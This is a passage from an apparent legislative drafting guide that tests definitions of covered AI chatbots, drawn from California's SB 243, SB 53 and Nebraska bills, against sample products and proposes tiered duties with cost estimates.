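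The compute clause gets a perfect score for attacks partly because the list happens to leave out cases the clause would miss, such as an efficient model trained below the threshold or the well-funded laboratory with low sales described earlier. For every number in a clause, the list should include a product just above it, one just below it, and at least one dangerous product that the clause misses because of that number.

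The errors also differ in importance. The million-user clause misses only the companion app, which has 0.2 percent of the two target products' combined users, but each of its users may face a much higher risk. The drafter can weight the two kinds of error differently.

If missing a product is three times as bad as wrongly covering one, the compute clause scores 4 on dependence (lower is better). The SB 243 definition scores between 0 and 3, depending on how courts resolve the three doubtful cells. The conversation clause scores 3 or 4, and the million-user clause scores between 3 and 5. These weights would suit a law that requires a notice and a crisis referral, because those requirements put little burden on a harmless product.

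A ban needs the opposite weights. If wrongly covering a product is three times as bad as missing one, the SB 243 definition could score anywhere from 0 to 9, while the compute clause again scores 4. A drafter should therefore settle the doubtful cells before attaching a ban to that definition. In 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064, a bill that would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behavior. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, he thought the bill's broad restrictions could unintentionally lead to a total ban.

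SB 53's criteria for reviewing its own definitions, in the text archived by AGORA, can help choose between clauses with similar scores. Under these criteria, a definition is better if it can be applied early, is simple and can be checked by outsiders. The million-user clause can only be applied late, but it does fairly well on the other two criteria. SB 243's definition meets all of them except simplicity.

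### What a change of clause does

In Nebraska, the Saving Human Connection Act, the source of the conversation clause, replaced the text of the million-user bill, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026). The change raised the number of the six products that were clearly covered from one, the general assistant, to five.

The duties became heavier at the same time. The original bill mainly required large chatbot providers to publish a safety plan and report incidents. The replacement would have required platforms to put users' interests ahead of profit and to keep minors away from chatbots' human-like features. The reach of the new text therefore also depends on the phrase "human-like features", and the drafter should test that phrase against the list too. The handbook by Adams and colleagues similarly advises treating related terms such as "developer" or "high-risk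 system" as part of the definition.

A drafter should test the text of the clause rather than a summary of it. Under the committee's mistaken figure of 10 million users, the tutor and the game character would both clearly fall outside the law.

### Revising the clause

Published guidance differs somewhat on where to find better wording. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law from three advocacy groups, reuses language from enacted laws and existing bills where possible and is written to withstand constitutional challenges. Adams and colleagues warn that legislators often copy whole definitions with little understanding of the assumptions behind them. Borrowed wording is a good starting point because lawyers and perhaps courts have already examined it, but the drafter should test it again against the harm the new law addresses and the duties it imposes.

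Borrowing wording from Nebraska's million-user clause can resolve one of SB 243's three doubtful cases. That clause covers only services that let "an ordinary person" hold conversations. With the same limit in SB 243's definition, the API model would clearly not be covered, though a company that built a companion on the model still would be.

Legislators need to decide whether the law should cover the tutor. If they want to leave it out, they could exempt chatbots that a school provides and supervises. An exemption for "educational tools" would be riskier, because the maker of the general assistant could argue that a study mode makes the whole product educational.

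Another *Committee Statement* from the Nebraska Legislature, on the state's Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, describes an amendment that exempts programs a business uses "solely for customer service" or strictly to give information about its products, services and customer accounts. This clearly exempts a bot that only tracks parcels, but "solely" leaves the same doubt about the shoe shop's bot as "only" does in SB 243.

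Under the exemption suggested earlier, for bots that send no unrequested messages and don't remember personal conversations, the law clearly covers the shop's bot until the shop deletes those memories. This counts as an error, because the bot is on the list as one the law should leave out. But the list may need changing instead. A bot that remembers lonely customers and asks after them every night poses some of the risk the law is meant to address, so the drafter could replace the entry with two, one for a bot with personal memory and one for a bot without. Tomić and Štimac describe defining a policy problem as a repeated process, in which policymakers start from an oversimplified idea and return to it as they learn more.

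With these changes, the clause covers the general assistant, the companion app and the shop's bot with memory, and excludes the rest. The drafter then tests the whole list again, because a phrase that corrects one result can easily make another wrong.

### Joining conditions with "and" and "or"

Adding a condition with "and" can only narrow a clause, so it can remove wrongly covered products if they have something in common that the rightly covered ones lack. Adding an alternative with "or" can only widen the clause, so it can bring in missed products if they have something in common.

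Joining two tests with "and" or "or" can also remove doubt. Suppose the drafter keeps SB 243's original definition but adds "and has at least one million monthly users". The shop's bot is then clearly excluded because it has too few users, whether or not it meets social needs. However, the added condition also excludes the companion app. With "or", a product is covered if it clearly meets one of the tests. Under a clause that covers companion chatbots *or* models above the compute threshold, the API model is covered because it is above the threshold, whatever "a user" means.

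An added condition may have no effect at first and then gradually narrow the law. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the $100 million cost condition in SB 1047's final version changed nothing in the short term, because training above the compute threshold already cost more than that. At the chip price used earlier, 10²⁶ operations cost about $125 million. If prices fell by 30 percent a year, the same training would cost about $43 million after three years, and a model would need more than 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations to reach $100 million. A drafter should test the clause on products expected in a few years as well as today's.

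Using both "and" and "or" in one sentence can make a clause ambiguous, as in "a chatbot with memory and push notifications or one million users". The clause would cover an encyclopedia's chatbot with 2 million users and no memory if one million users is enough by itself, but not if every covered chatbot needs memory. California's statutes avoid this by listing numbered conditions under words such as "all of the following".

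Joining triggers for unrelated harms with "or" causes a different problem if every company the law covers has the same duties. The companion app's five employees would have to write a plan about biological weapons, and the API developer would have to limit the length of children's chats. Nebraska's original bill avoided this by giving each harm its own trigger and plan, with a few shared duties, such as responding to incidents. The bill would still have missed the companion app, which was too small for either trigger.

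### Light duties for many, heavy duties for few

A law with tiers has several triggers, each with its own duties. SB 53 sets its tiers by revenue, and Adam's Law sets its tiers partly by whether an operator allows children to use its chatbot. But Adam's Law has no lighter tier for small companies that allow children. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded a complaint from the American Innovators Network that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups. The final text reduces the burden a little by letting an operator do one risk assessment for a set of comparable chatbots.

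A tiered law on emotional dependence could combine three of the clauses tested here. The table assumes that the drafter has added "an ordinary person" to the conversation clause and that the shop has deleted its customers' personal chats.

| Trigger | Duties | Products covered |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation clause | Tell users that they are talking to a machine; refer them to a crisis line | All except the API model |
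| Revised SB 243 definition | Limit memory, notifications and session length for children | General assistant, companion app |
| Revised SB 243 definition and one million monthly users | Independent audit every year | General assistant |

Suppose the basic duties cost each company $2,000 a year, the limits for children $50,000 and an audit $500,000. If the law used only the conversation clause and imposed every duty on all five products it covers, the total would be $2.76 million a year. Tiers would reduce the total to $610,000 and the companion app's costs from $2.76 per user to 26 cents. The conversation clause would still wrongly cover three products that cause little dependence, but each company would pay only $2,000 a year for them.

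The draft clause never requires an audit of the companion app, which may be the riskiest product per user. Lowering the threshold to 200,000 users would bring it in, along with many other small services. It would be better for the top tier to also require an audit after a serious incident, whatever the product's size. Nebraska's original bill has a usable definition of such an incident: behavior toward a minor that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. This trigger applies only after a child has been hurt, so the limits that might prevent the first incident should stay in the middle tier, which has no minimum size.
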